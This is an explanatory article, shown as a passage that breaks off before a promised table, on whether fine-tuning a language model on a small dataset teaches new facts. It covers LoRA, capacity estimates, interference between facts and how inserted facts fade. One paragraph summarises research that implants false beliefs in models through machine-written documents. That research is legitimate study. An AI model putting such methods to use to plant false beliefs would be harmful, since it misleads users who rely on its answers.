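# How much a small fine-tuning dataset can change what a large language model knows

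## What it means for a model to know a fact, and what fine-tuning changes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset after the main training run. Companies fine-tune models to get a house style, a fixed output format or better results on a narrow job, and many also hope the model will learn new information from the data. Whether it does depends on the data, the method and what counts as having learned a fact.

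Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on a specification sheet, a manual and some announcements for a product it has just launched, about thirty pages in all. Customers then use the model with no documents in the prompt. One asks for the product's lowest safe operating temperature, which is in the manual. The model may give the right figure, or it may reply in the cheerful tone of the announcements, with the right product name and a made-up temperature. A customer who hasn't read the manual can't tell whether the temperature is correct.

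### How training changes a model

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It does this mostly by multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices, whose entries are the model's weights, or parameters. Large models have billions of weights but no separate table of facts. Stored knowledge means the facts a model can produce from its weights alone, with no document in the prompt.

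Training sets the weights. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares it to fitting a curve through data points: one defines a cost, then tunes the parameters until the cost on the data is small. For a language model the cost is the next-token loss,

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for all the weights and xₜ for the token at position t. Suppose the training text includes the sentence "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C", an invented fact from O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*. After "melts when", a model that has already trained on a great deal of ordinary text, but never on this sentence, will probably favour "heated". If "cooled" gets 1%, that token adds 4.6 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At 50% it would add 0.7.

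To lower the loss, the training program computes the gradient, which holds one slope for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A gradient step then moves every weight slightly against its slope,

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ),

with the learning rate η setting the size of the move. Usually the program averages the gradient over a minibatch of several texts, and it uses a refined version of the rule. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) names AdamW as the default, a method that carries over part of the gradients from earlier steps.

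The training step that makes "cooled" more probable in one sentence changes weights that the model also uses for every other sentence, so nothing in the update rule confines the effect to Zorvathine. The loss also counts all tokens equally. Most tokens in a product manual are ordinary prose, so the loss can fall a long way as the model learns the manual's phrasing, even if it still poorly predicts the few tokens that carry the facts. A falling training loss is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the facts.

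Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a vast body of text. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, worked with saved copies of the open model OLMo, the latest of which had trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens. The company's thirty pages come to roughly 10,000 tokens. Fine-tuning uses the same learning rule as pretraining, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as pretraining on a much smaller and better dataset. Some researchers fine-tune on whole documents, as in pretraining, while others use pairs of prompt and answer and compute the loss on the answer only.

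Full fine-tuning updates every weight. For a large model this is expensive, and many of the experiments on new facts use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. They leave each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and add a trainable correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, so LoRA trains 131,072 values, or 0.8% as many. B starts at zero and A at random values, so the correction BA is zero at first and training starts from the pretrained model. LoRA also multiplies BA by a constant. After training, one can add the scaled BA to W₀, and the model then runs as fast as it did before fine-tuning.

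LoRA generally changes every entry of the matrix, even though it trains only 0.8% as many numbers as the matrix contains, because the product BA is itself 4,096 by 4,096 and its entries are generally all nonzero. The low rank limits how varied the change can be. For an input x, the update adds BAx to the output. A first reduces x to 16 numbers, and the correction depends on x only through those numbers.

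### How to tell whether a model has learned a fact

For years, researchers usually tested whether a model knew a fact by having it fill in a blank. If it completed "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", they said that it knew the capital of Germany. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares this test with definitions of knowledge from philosophy and finds it too lenient. The same model may answer "Hamburg" when the sentence is reworded. The paper also asks whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. Several of the philosophical accounts it reviews require a belief to cohere with its consequences before it counts as knowledge.

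No single test has replaced the fill-in-the-blank test. Researchers use a range of tests, which can be ordered from those that detect the faintest trace of a fact to those that detect something close to conviction. O'Neill and colleagues wrote the paraphrase and inference questions in this table. The other rows adapt the same fact to the kinds of tests that other researchers use.

| Test | Applied to Zorvathine | A pass |
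|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Compute the probability of "cooled" after "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when", before and after training | The probability has risen |
| Word-for-word completion | Give the model the same opening and let it continue | "cooled below −10 °C" |
| Paraphrase | "What happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C?" | It melts |
| Inference | "Would a Zorvathine vessel stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen?" | No, the cold would melt it |
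| Use in a task | Request code for a temperature alarm in a Zorvathine warehouse | The alarm sounds when the warehouse gets too cold |
| Resistance to challenge | Argue over several turns that metals melt only when heated | The model keeps to the fact |

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the natural logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the question and the answer's earlier tokens. It is by far the most sensitive of these measures. If training raises the probability of "cooled" from one in a million to one in a thousand, the log-probability rises by 6.9, but the model will still write "heated" nearly every time. The measure is therefore good for detecting weak learning, though a rise is poor evidence that anyone could get the fact out of the model.

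A model that passes a lower test may still fail a higher one, and the gap can be wide at almost any level. Near the bottom, a model can hold a usable signal for an answer that it never gives. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three open models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. It also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a candidate answer was correct. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. These were facts from pretraining, and the signal came from inside the network rather than from its output probabilities, so the result does not carry over directly to fine-tuning. It does show that a model's failure to give an answer is weak evidence that it lacks the information.

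O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap between reciting a fact and reasoning with it by grading each answer twice. If a model answers the question about the vessel of liquid nitrogen by saying only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, it has stated the fact without applying it. The lenient grade accepts this answer and the strict grade does not. When they trained models repeatedly on one sentence, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy. With 24 varied examples of the same fact, the difference shrank to 3 or 4 points. Models trained on the single sentence could therefore often repeat a fact they could not apply, and a test of recall alone would not have revealed this.

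The most demanding tests of whether a model knows a fact come mostly from work on implanting false facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on machine-written documents that took a false claim for granted, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. They then had the models write code for a smart oven, estimate bakery maintenance budgets, find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and defend the claim against a second model over four turns. One model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training a model to adopt facts listed in its prompt works better than prompting the original model, but that the trained model abandons the belief when a user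 pushes back over several turns.

The ladder's order is convenient, but it doesn't always hold. Slocum and colleagues also tried editing selected weights directly, which often implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest. Resistance to challenge is also an odd test, since a model that gives up a false claim when given good arguments is behaving well, but it still helps measure how deeply training has implanted the claim.

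All of these tests need a comparison with the model before training. Slocum and colleagues found that the original model already tended to favour some of their false news events, because the false version was more plausible than what had happened. Invented facts reduce this problem. In O'Neill and colleagues' main experiment, the original model answered 4% of the questions correctly under lenient grading. It answered 91% correctly when the prompt included the fact, so it could handle the questions once it had the information.

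### Three meanings of "dilution"

People who doubt that a small dataset can teach a model facts often say the new information gets "diluted", a word that covers at least three different processes.

Chang and colleagues inserted passages about invented entities, including a fortieth government of Mars, into OLMo's pretraining data. The log-probability of the facts jumped after each insertion, then fell as training continued on other text. The researchers describe the gain as "diluted by subsequent forgetting".

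Other texts in the same minibatch dilute a new fact within a single training step, because the program averages the gradient over the batch. A text in a batch of eight contributes roughly an eighth of the update. Experiments differ widely in how much they dilute the new text, so a result from one may be a poor guide to another. O'Neill and colleagues used a batch size of one and trained on nothing but the new fact. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, replaced one text in each batch of eight, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 documents about their false claim with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Chang and colleagues, in their larger setting, placed each passage in one sequence out of 2,048.

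Dilution by overlap happens in the weights. In LoRA, the correction adds BAx to the output for an input x, and this is zero only if A maps x to zero or B maps Ax to zero. If the model represents Zorvathine and another metal by similar internal inputs, an update for one will also shift the output for the other, and a later update for the second can weaken the effect of the first. O'Neill and colleagues measured one form of this overlap, between the input directions of successive LoRA updates, on a scale from 0 (fully separate) to 1 (identical).

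These processes need different remedies. Repeating a fact later in training helps against the first, and giving it a larger share of the batch helps against the second. Neither does much when the model represents two facts in nearly the same way.

Sun and colleagues use "dilute" in another sense, to mean deliberately reducing unwanted spill-over from new data while the model keeps what it learned. Researchers call this spill-over "priming". For example, a model trained on a text that linked the colour vermilion with joy also began to describe polluted water as vermilion.

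### Two popular claims

A common piece of advice is that small datasets teach style, not facts. Waleed Kadous and Kourosh Hakhamaneshi make this claim in the title of a company blog post, *Fine tuning is for form, not facts*. OpenAI's *Question answering using embeddings-based search* (2022), a guide that has since been archived, makes the more qualified claim that fine-tuning suits specialised tasks and styles but is "less reliable for factual recall" than placing the relevant text in the prompt. It compares fine-tuning to studying for an exam a week ahead, and putting the text in the prompt to taking the exam with open notes. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the guide to a service the company is now winding down, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. Its list of suitable uses includes classification, translation and output format, but not adding facts.

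*LIMA* (2023) proposes a research version of the slogan, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly selects a format. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, and the slogan has the same problem. The slogan's "not facts" is also a very different claim from OpenAI's "less reliable than a document in the prompt". A model that answered 60% of the customers' questions correctly from its weights would be consistent with OpenAI's claim but would refute the slogan.

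The other claim is that a new fact gets lost among billions of parameters. Nakrani, writing for practitioners, holds that a fact in a handful of training examples is "easily drowned out by the vastly larger pre-training signal". The intuition rests on scale, since the company's 10,000 tokens are one part in 150 million of OLMo's 1.5 trillion. But the claim conflates the number of weights, which affects how much a model can store, with the amount of earlier text, which affects how firmly it already predicts something else. It is also a stronger claim than the one about style. If a new fact disappears among the parameters, even its log-probability should hardly move, or should soon return to where it was. If small datasets teach only style, the model may still learn to recite sentences from the manual, and the failures should begin when a customer words the question differently.

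## Theory: storage capacity and interference between facts

Measurements of how much models can store make it very unlikely that a new fact from a small dataset gets lost among billions of parameters for lack of room. New facts can still damage old ones in a model with plenty of room, because the model uses the same weights for facts about similar things.

### How many bits a model can store

Knowledge can be measured in bits. If all twelve months are equally likely, a person's birth month contains log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information. A model that gives the correct month a probability of one half is missing one of those bits, so it has stored about 2.6.

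Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, turned this idea into a measure of capacity. They invented between 10,000 and 10 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote short biographies from templates. Since chance decided every value, they knew how much there was to learn, about 47.6 bits per person without the name. They trained GPT-2-style models on nothing but these biographies until each fact had come up 1,000 times. Then they added up the loss on the tokens that carry facts, so that a model got no credit for predicting the phrasing. Their capacity ratio is

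R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (log₂ S₀ − value loss)] / P,

with both losses in bits per person. N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, and P the number of parameters. A model that guesses the attributes at random has a value loss of log₂ S₀ and earns nothing for them. For models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, the peak was consistently at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3.

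Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity using random data instead of facts. They trained small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another. If a trained model can encode a sequence in 100 bits, it must have memorised the other 604. As the researchers added sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at what they took to be the model's capacity. This capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit, and their overall estimate is about 3.6.

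The two figures differ partly because the methods count different things. *Linger and Lose* (2026) applied both kinds of estimator to the same models, and at 16-bit precision the Morris-style estimate was about 1.5 to 2.1 times higher. The paper attributes the excess to information about individual people outside the six attributes that the other method scores. The number of bits per parameter also depends on the model and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar test with random labels on another family of small transformers and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

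None of this matters much for a small dataset. Suppose a company wants to teach an 8-billion-parameter model 1,000 facts of 50 bits each, with each fact holding about as much information as one of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. At 2 bits per parameter, the model can store 16 billion bits, so the 50,000 bits of new facts would fill about 0.0003% of its capacity. At 0.8 bits per parameter, they would fill about 0.0008%. Memorising the company's thirty pages word for word, treated as 10,000 random tokens of 17 bits each, would still take only about 0.001% of capacity at 2 bits per parameter.

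Training doesn't always fill a model's capacity, however. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter when models saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. When they also mixed in seven junk tokens for every useful one, the models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge. Dilution by other training data can therefore keep a model from storing a fact even when most of its capacity is unused.

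### Full models and small adapters

A stronger version of the objection is that pretraining has already used up the model's capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen. The researchers pretrained models with 6 million parameters on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish while penalising changes in their predictions on text the models had generated. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

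Large models may well be closer to full than their parameter counts suggest. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. But even if a model of that size were completely full, it would hold the equivalent of 320 million 50-bit facts and would lose only about a thousand of them to store a thousand new ones. Marek and colleagues were trying to improve their small models' grasp of a whole language, which requires much more capacity.

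LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, so it might run out of capacity first. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured LoRA's capacity with random sequences and found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on a small model, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. A rank-16 update to a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable parameters, so at 2 bits each it could hold about 5,000 facts of 50 bits. Adapters usually modify many such matrices.

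An adapter's capacity also depends on which layers it is attached to. On a model with half a billion parameters, Tan and colleagues stored 2.27 bits per parameter in adapters on the MLP layers, which process each token position separately, but only 0.53 in adapters on the attention layers, which pass information between positions. They also found that before fine-tuning, the same model needed 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence containing 704 bits of information, because it assigned higher probability to ordinary text. The adapter had to correct this bias before it could store anything measurable. A fact like Zorvathine melting when cooled presumably requires a similar correction, however much capacity is free.

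### Facts as keys and answers

Since a thousand facts need so little space, any damage they do to old facts needs another explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, offer one that treats the model's factual store as a single matrix. Each subject x, such as Milan, has a key kₓ, the list of d numbers with which the model represents it internally. Each possible answer y, such as Italy, has a vector u_y of the same length. The matrix is a sum with one term per fact,

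W = Σₓ u_f(x) kₓᵀ,

where f(x) is the stored answer for x, and u kᵀ is the table of all products of an entry of u with an entry of k. To answer a question about x, the model computes a score for every candidate,

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W kₓ,

and picks the highest. If one substitutes the sum for W, the score becomes

s_y(x) = Σₓ′ (u_y · u_f(x′)) (kₓ′ · kₓ).

For vectors of length 1, Milan's own entry adds 1 to Italy's score. Every other entry adds the overlap between its answer and Italy times the overlap between its key and Milan's key. These extra terms would vanish if all the keys were at right angles to each other, but a space of d dimensions can hold only d such keys. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), whose model Kaplan and colleagues build on, proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a d by d matrix with random keys can store about d² associations,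 up to logarithmic factors. For d = 4,096, that is 16.8 million before the logarithmic factors, compared with 4,096 for keys at right angles. A matrix that stores more than d facts therefore has some interference between them.

Fine-tuning adds to the same matrix. Take a new fact with subject x_j and answer a_j, and let p_y be the probability that the model currently gives to answer y. The loss is −log p of the right answer. Its slope with respect to the score s_y is p_y − 1 for the right answer and p_y for every other. Since s_y = u_yᵀ W k_j, the slope with respect to the whole matrix is

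∇L = (ū − u_aⱼ) k_jᵀ,

where ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by their probabilities. One gradient step with learning rate η therefore adds

ΔW = η (u_aⱼ − ū) k_jᵀ.

This is a matrix of rank one, with the same form as a single entry in the original sum. For an old subject h, it changes the score of answer y by

δ_y(h) = η [u_y · (u_aⱼ − ū)] × (k_j · k_h).

The bracketed term depends only on the answers. The old subject appears only in the last factor, the overlap of the two keys, which Kaplan and colleagues call ρ_jh.

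Suppose the model is learning that Bergadena, an invented town, is in Greece, and at first gives Greece a probability of 10% and Italy 30%. For simplicity, assume the answer vectors are at right angles. One step then raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 0.9η and lowers Italy's by 0.3η. If Milan's key overlaps with Bergadena's by 0.7, the same step raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.63η and lowers Italy's by 0.21η, so Italy's lead over Greece shrinks by 0.84η. With an overlap of 0.1, it would shrink by 0.12η. As the model becomes sure of the new fact, ū approaches the vector for Greece, so the updates and the damage they do shrink toward zero.

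### Adding up many new facts

A fine-tuning set with M new facts makes M such changes. They push Milan towards different countries and partly cancel, much as the steps of a random walk do, so the typical net push grows with the square root of the sum of squares. Kaplan and colleagues call that sum the accumulated overlap,

S_h = Σⱼ ρ_jh² = M × (mean squared overlap with h).

Under some simplifying assumptions, the variance of the random part of the change is provably at most a constant times η²S_h/d. The change also includes a systematic pull towards the new answers, which stays bounded as M grows and fades as the model learns the new facts.

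Whether Milan survives depends on its margin m_h, the lead of Italy's score over the runner-up before fine-tuning. The model forgets the fact when the pushes exceed that lead. If the random part roughly follows a bell curve, then

Pr[forget h] ≈ g( m_h / (η √(S_h/d)) ),

where g is a decreasing function. Four times as many new facts double the typical push, and so does doubling every overlap. A fact with a wide margin can absorb more of this. A larger dimension d helps because unrelated answer vectors overlap less in a bigger space, typically by about 1/√d, so a push towards one country moves the scores of the others less.

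Independent studies give some support to parts of this. In tests on real questions, Kaplan and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered a model's accuracy by about 21 points on facts it had previously answered inconsistently, compared with 13 points on facts it had always answered correctly. This fits the prediction about margins if inconsistent answers indicate a small margin. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived a very similar result for knowledge editing, which writes a single fact into chosen weights by formula. In their derivation, the damage to an old fact is the sum, over all edits, of the change in each edited value multiplied by a measure of key overlap. They found this overlap in every layer of every model they examined, but less of it in larger models.

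The role of the learning rate is less clear. Marek and colleagues found that lower rates reduce forgetting, but their models then needed proportionally more steps to reach the same loss. The formula counts one step per fact, so it doesn't explain why many small steps should cause less forgetting than a few large ones.

### A million invented places

Kaplan and colleagues tested the overlap account against two rivals. If a model forgets because it runs out of room, the damage should depend on how many facts it learns. If training on unfamiliar facts merely teaches it to guess, any unfamiliar facts should cause the damage. Only the overlap account predicts that the damage will depend heavily on the names of the new subjects.

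They therefore taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters which countries invented places are in, using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 places. Some names recombined the tokens of real place names, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question wording was the same for both, and each place got a real country at random. The model learned all the new facts in every condition. They then tested it on real facts that it had known before and that weren't in the training data, and measured how far its accuracy had fallen from its peak.

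Accuracy on the old facts fell by 39 points with a million city-like names, but by only 0 to 4 points with random identifiers at every scale. Both sets had the same number of facts, so neither a lack of room nor a general habit of guessing can easily explain the gap. Lack of room was already an unlikely explanation, because a choice among some 200 countries takes less than 8 bits to store, and a million such answers would take up about 0.3% of the model's capacity at 2 bits per parameter. Replacing the real countries with invented names or random labels also made little difference. The drop at a million facts stayed at 38 to 41 points for city-like names and at 4 for identifiers.

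Every identifier begins with "Loc_", which may give the model an easy way to keep the new facts apart. A graded version of the experiment, with 10,000 new facts per condition, partly addresses this concern. The researchers replaced one or two tokens of each city-like name with tokens of the kind used in the identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the names were to those of real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors that point the same way. They also trained a simple classifier on the same representations to recognise cities.

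| Names of the new places | Cosine similarity to real cities | Classifier's probability of "city" | Drop on old facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The order is the same in every column. The cosine values come from the model's last layer, but the order was the same at every layer except the earliest ones and in two repeat runs. The classifier results are weaker evidence, because the classifier worked reliably only in the last few layers and one of its two repeat runs showed no clear order.

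### Where the formula and the measurements part

Kaplan and colleagues present their account as qualitative. It predicts which conditions should cause more forgetting, but not how much. The first-order calculation adds up separate steps as though each started from the original model, and it assumes that fine-tuning does not move the keys. In their experiments, the internal representations of the old subjects did move, by about 11% on their measure with city-like names and 5% with identifiers. The proof also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, whereas a million places share a few hundred countries. The experiment covers only one relation, from place to country, in one small model.

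Although the rankings don't show it, the reported numbers also conflict with the formula when overlap is measured by raw cosine similarity. If identifiers have a mean cosine similarity of 0.45 to real cities, a million of them give an average S_h of at least 200,000. Ten thousand city-like names can't give more than 10,000, even if they overlap perfectly. The formula would predict far more forgetting from the million identifiers, yet at most 4 points were lost with them and 10.3 with the city-like names. So some or all of the raw cosine similarity must not count toward the overlap that causes forgetting.

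A likely reason is that nearly all keys have something in common. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, build this into a similar model by writing each key as

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ,

where μ is a direction that all the keys share, eᵢ is particular to one fact, and α sets the strength of the shared part. When the new answers are spread over all the possible answers, the pushes along μ largely cancel. Kaplan and colleagues gave the countries roughly equal shares, so much of the 0.45 may have done no harm. The part that does the damage would then be the further resemblance between Bergadena and actual cities.

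The shared part matters when the new answers are concentrated in one region. Palit and colleagues trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, each drawing its answers from its own list. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second list. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered even though the model never saw those facts again, and then slowly declined.

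One explanation is that the first updates shift all the old representations in the same direction, towards the new answers. This hides the old facts but leaves the differences between them almost intact. The model also rescales its internal states to a fixed size, so a large common shift shrinks the differences between facts. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, and training removes it. The changes specific to each fact remain and accumulate, causing the slow decline.

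The researchers then looked for the same effect in a pretrained model, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters. When the model was fine-tuned on invented people with random employers and cities, its recall of old facts fell, recovered, and then declined again. When it was fine-tuned on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. In the product data, the type of product hints at the type of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful to the model. Removing the strongest single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

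This was one model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways. But it means that a fall in accuracy on old facts can be partly a loss of access to them. Kaplan and colleagues' 39-point fall is probably mostly the slower, lasting kind, because their new answers were spread over the same countries as the old ones. A company's thirty pages about one product look more like the concentrated case, in which much of what the model seems to have forgotten may still be in its weights. Later training on similar products can also interfere with the company's own facts once the model has learned them. This is why some researchers try to keep successive LoRA updates at right angles to each other. Kaplan and colleagues reduced forgetting by freezing weights or by self-distillation, which holds the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy.

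## Passages inserted during pretraining: how fast a new fact fades

Most fine-tuning experiments can't measure how quickly, if at all, training on other text weakens a new fact, because they stop once the model has learned the material. To measure this, researchers insert invented passages into the data of a model that is still in pretraining, then continue pretraining.

### The founding experiment

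Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that do not exist, such as a Martian government. They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from copies saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The rest of the training data was the same data OLMo's developers had used. Forty passages appeared once, forty appeared ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart, and forty appeared ten times in different wordings. Ordinary training then continued, bringing the total to 2,500 steps.

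Each passage came with 15 fill-in-the-blank tests, or probes, for a total of 1,800. Five of the 15 each repeat a sentence from the passage without its last phrase. In "Mars […] underwent significant political reform under", for example, the missing phrase is "Zorgon's leadership". Another five reword those sentences but keep the same missing phrases. The last five are meant to require combining several sentences, although some of the published examples are little more than rewordings. The researchers measured the log-probability of each missing phrase after every training step.

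Because the optimizer carries over part of each gradient, the gain from a passage keeps growing for a few steps, and Chang and colleagues look for the highest log-probability within 50 steps of each exposure. Let ℓ(t) be the log-probability of the missing phrase at step t, let tᵢ be the step of the i-th exposure, and let tᵢ* be the step of the peak that follows it. The effectivity of an exposure is the immediate gain,

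E(i) = ℓ(tᵢ*) − ℓ(tᵢ).

Retainability is the share of the total gain that is left t steps after the peak that follows the last exposure, N:

R(t) = [ℓ(t_N* + t) − ℓ(t₁)] / [ℓ(t_N*) − ℓ(t₁)].

Suppose the phrase starts at a log-probability of −12 and peaks at −11.4 after the first exposure. The effectivity is 0.6, making the phrase 1.8 times as probable. It falls to −11.7 before the second exposure, which raises it to −11.2, an effectivity of 0.5. After ten exposures it peaks at −9, for a total gain of 3. If it has fallen to −11 a thousand steps later, retainability is one third. The phrase is still 2.7 times as probable as it was at the start, but its probability is only about 17 in a million, so the model will almost never write it.

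The real curves had this sawtooth shape, with each exposure starting from a slightly higher point than the last. Gains were largest for the exact sentences, smaller for rewordings and smallest for the combined questions. At the same learning rate, the 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one. The checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than the one pretrained on 170 billion, even when the researchers gave all the checkpoints the same constant learning rate.

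Repeating a passage word for word produced larger immediate gains than rewording it, on all three kinds of probe. But the 7-billion-parameter model lost those gains faster, and after 2,000 steps it did about equally well on both groups of passages.

### How fast the gain decays

Retainability fell roughly in a straight line when Chang and colleagues plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps:

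R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂/t₁).

The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but its numbers are consistent only with base 10, so the decay constant a is the share of the peak gain that the model loses each time the number of steps grows tenfold. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, tested on exact sentences from repeated passages, a was 0.25, and the fitted line reaches zero after about 25,000 steps. On that line, 60% of the gain is left after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000.

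This table gives the decay constants at the 500-billion-token checkpoint. In each pair, the left value is for passages repeated verbatim and the right value is for reworded passages.

| Probe | 7B, batch of 2,048 | 1B, batch of 2,048 | 7B, batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence | 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.24 / 0.26 | 0.31 / 0.31 |
| Rewording | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.22 / 0.26 | 0.29 / 0.32 |
| Combination | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.26 |

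Rewording has a clear advantage only in the first column. The smaller model forgot reworded passages slightly faster at this checkpoint, though not at the later one, and the difference disappeared with small batches. Slower forgetting is therefore a weak argument for varied wording. A stronger argument is that varied restatements help a model recall a fact when a question is phrased differently, which other experiments test directly.

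With a batch of 128, which dilutes each passage less, each exposure produced a larger gain, but the gain disappeared sooner. The point where the fitted line reaches zero moved from about 105 billion tokens of further training to about 2.8 billion. Much of that 37-fold drop occurs because each small-batch step processes one-sixteenth as many tokens. Measured in steps, the drop is from 25,000 to a little under 11,000. The researchers also restarted the optimizer for the small-batch runs but not for the large-batch ones, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

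Chang and colleagues use the zero point to explain why language models are poor at rare facts. If a fact appears less often than once per this interval, each gain fades completely before the next, and no amount of pretraining will teach it. They call the longest interval at which a model can still learn a fact the learnability threshold. If that threshold is 105 billion tokens, a fact would have to appear about 14 times, evenly spaced, in a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens just for each gain to last until the next.

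The estimate of zero at 25,000 steps is somewhat doubtful because it is a long extrapolation from an experiment that followed the passages for only about 1,600 steps after the last exposure. The paper also calls the decay a power law, but a straight line against log t is logarithmic decay. The difference matters because a true power law never reaches zero, so there would be no hard threshold.

*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) derives a softer one. In its simplest model, a pattern has a strength w that moves towards a target θ whenever the pattern appears and shrinks by a fraction d at every step:

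w_new = (1 − d)[w + ηx(θ − w)],

where x is 1 if the pattern appears at that step and 0 otherwise. If it appears with probability p, the average strength settles at

w = θ r/(r + d), with r = (1 − d)ηp.

On this account, a pattern whose reinforcement r equals the forgetting rate d stays at half strength. With d = 0.0001 and η = 0.1, a fact that appears about once every 1,000 steps settles at half strength, one that appears every 100 steps at 91%, and one that appears every 10,000 steps at 9%, so rare facts are weak but not absent.

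### Following a single exposure for longer

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on the long run in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran the final 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's base training after swapping in one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The documents were mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. They could compare the result with a model trained without the new documents, because the Allen Institute for AI had already released a run that otherwise used the same data in the same order.

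In 4,832 of the pairs, the model trained once on a document it had never seen. By the end, that document's log-probability had risen 0.0221 per token more than its partner's, which makes an average token about 2% more probable. The inserted document had the larger rise in 85% of pairs, so the effect is certainly real, but it is tiny. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of unseen documents, the researchers could identify only 3.8% of the inserted ones.

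The 24 checkpoints saved during the run show that the model forgot much of what it learned from early documents, although this was not visible in the final model, where early and late documents had left about equally strong traces. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates produced a peak of 0.084 per token and kept 21% of it, while those inserted after update 20,000 peaked at only 0.022 but kept 82%. The learning rate was falling to zero throughout, so the late documents taught the model less, but there was also less training afterwards to erase them, and these two effects happened to cancel.

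These measurements allow a check on Chang and colleagues' fitted line well beyond the range of their own observations. Banaei and colleagues took their first reading an average of 495 updates after the exposure, so the last column below divides the line's value in the middle of each range by its value at 495 updates.
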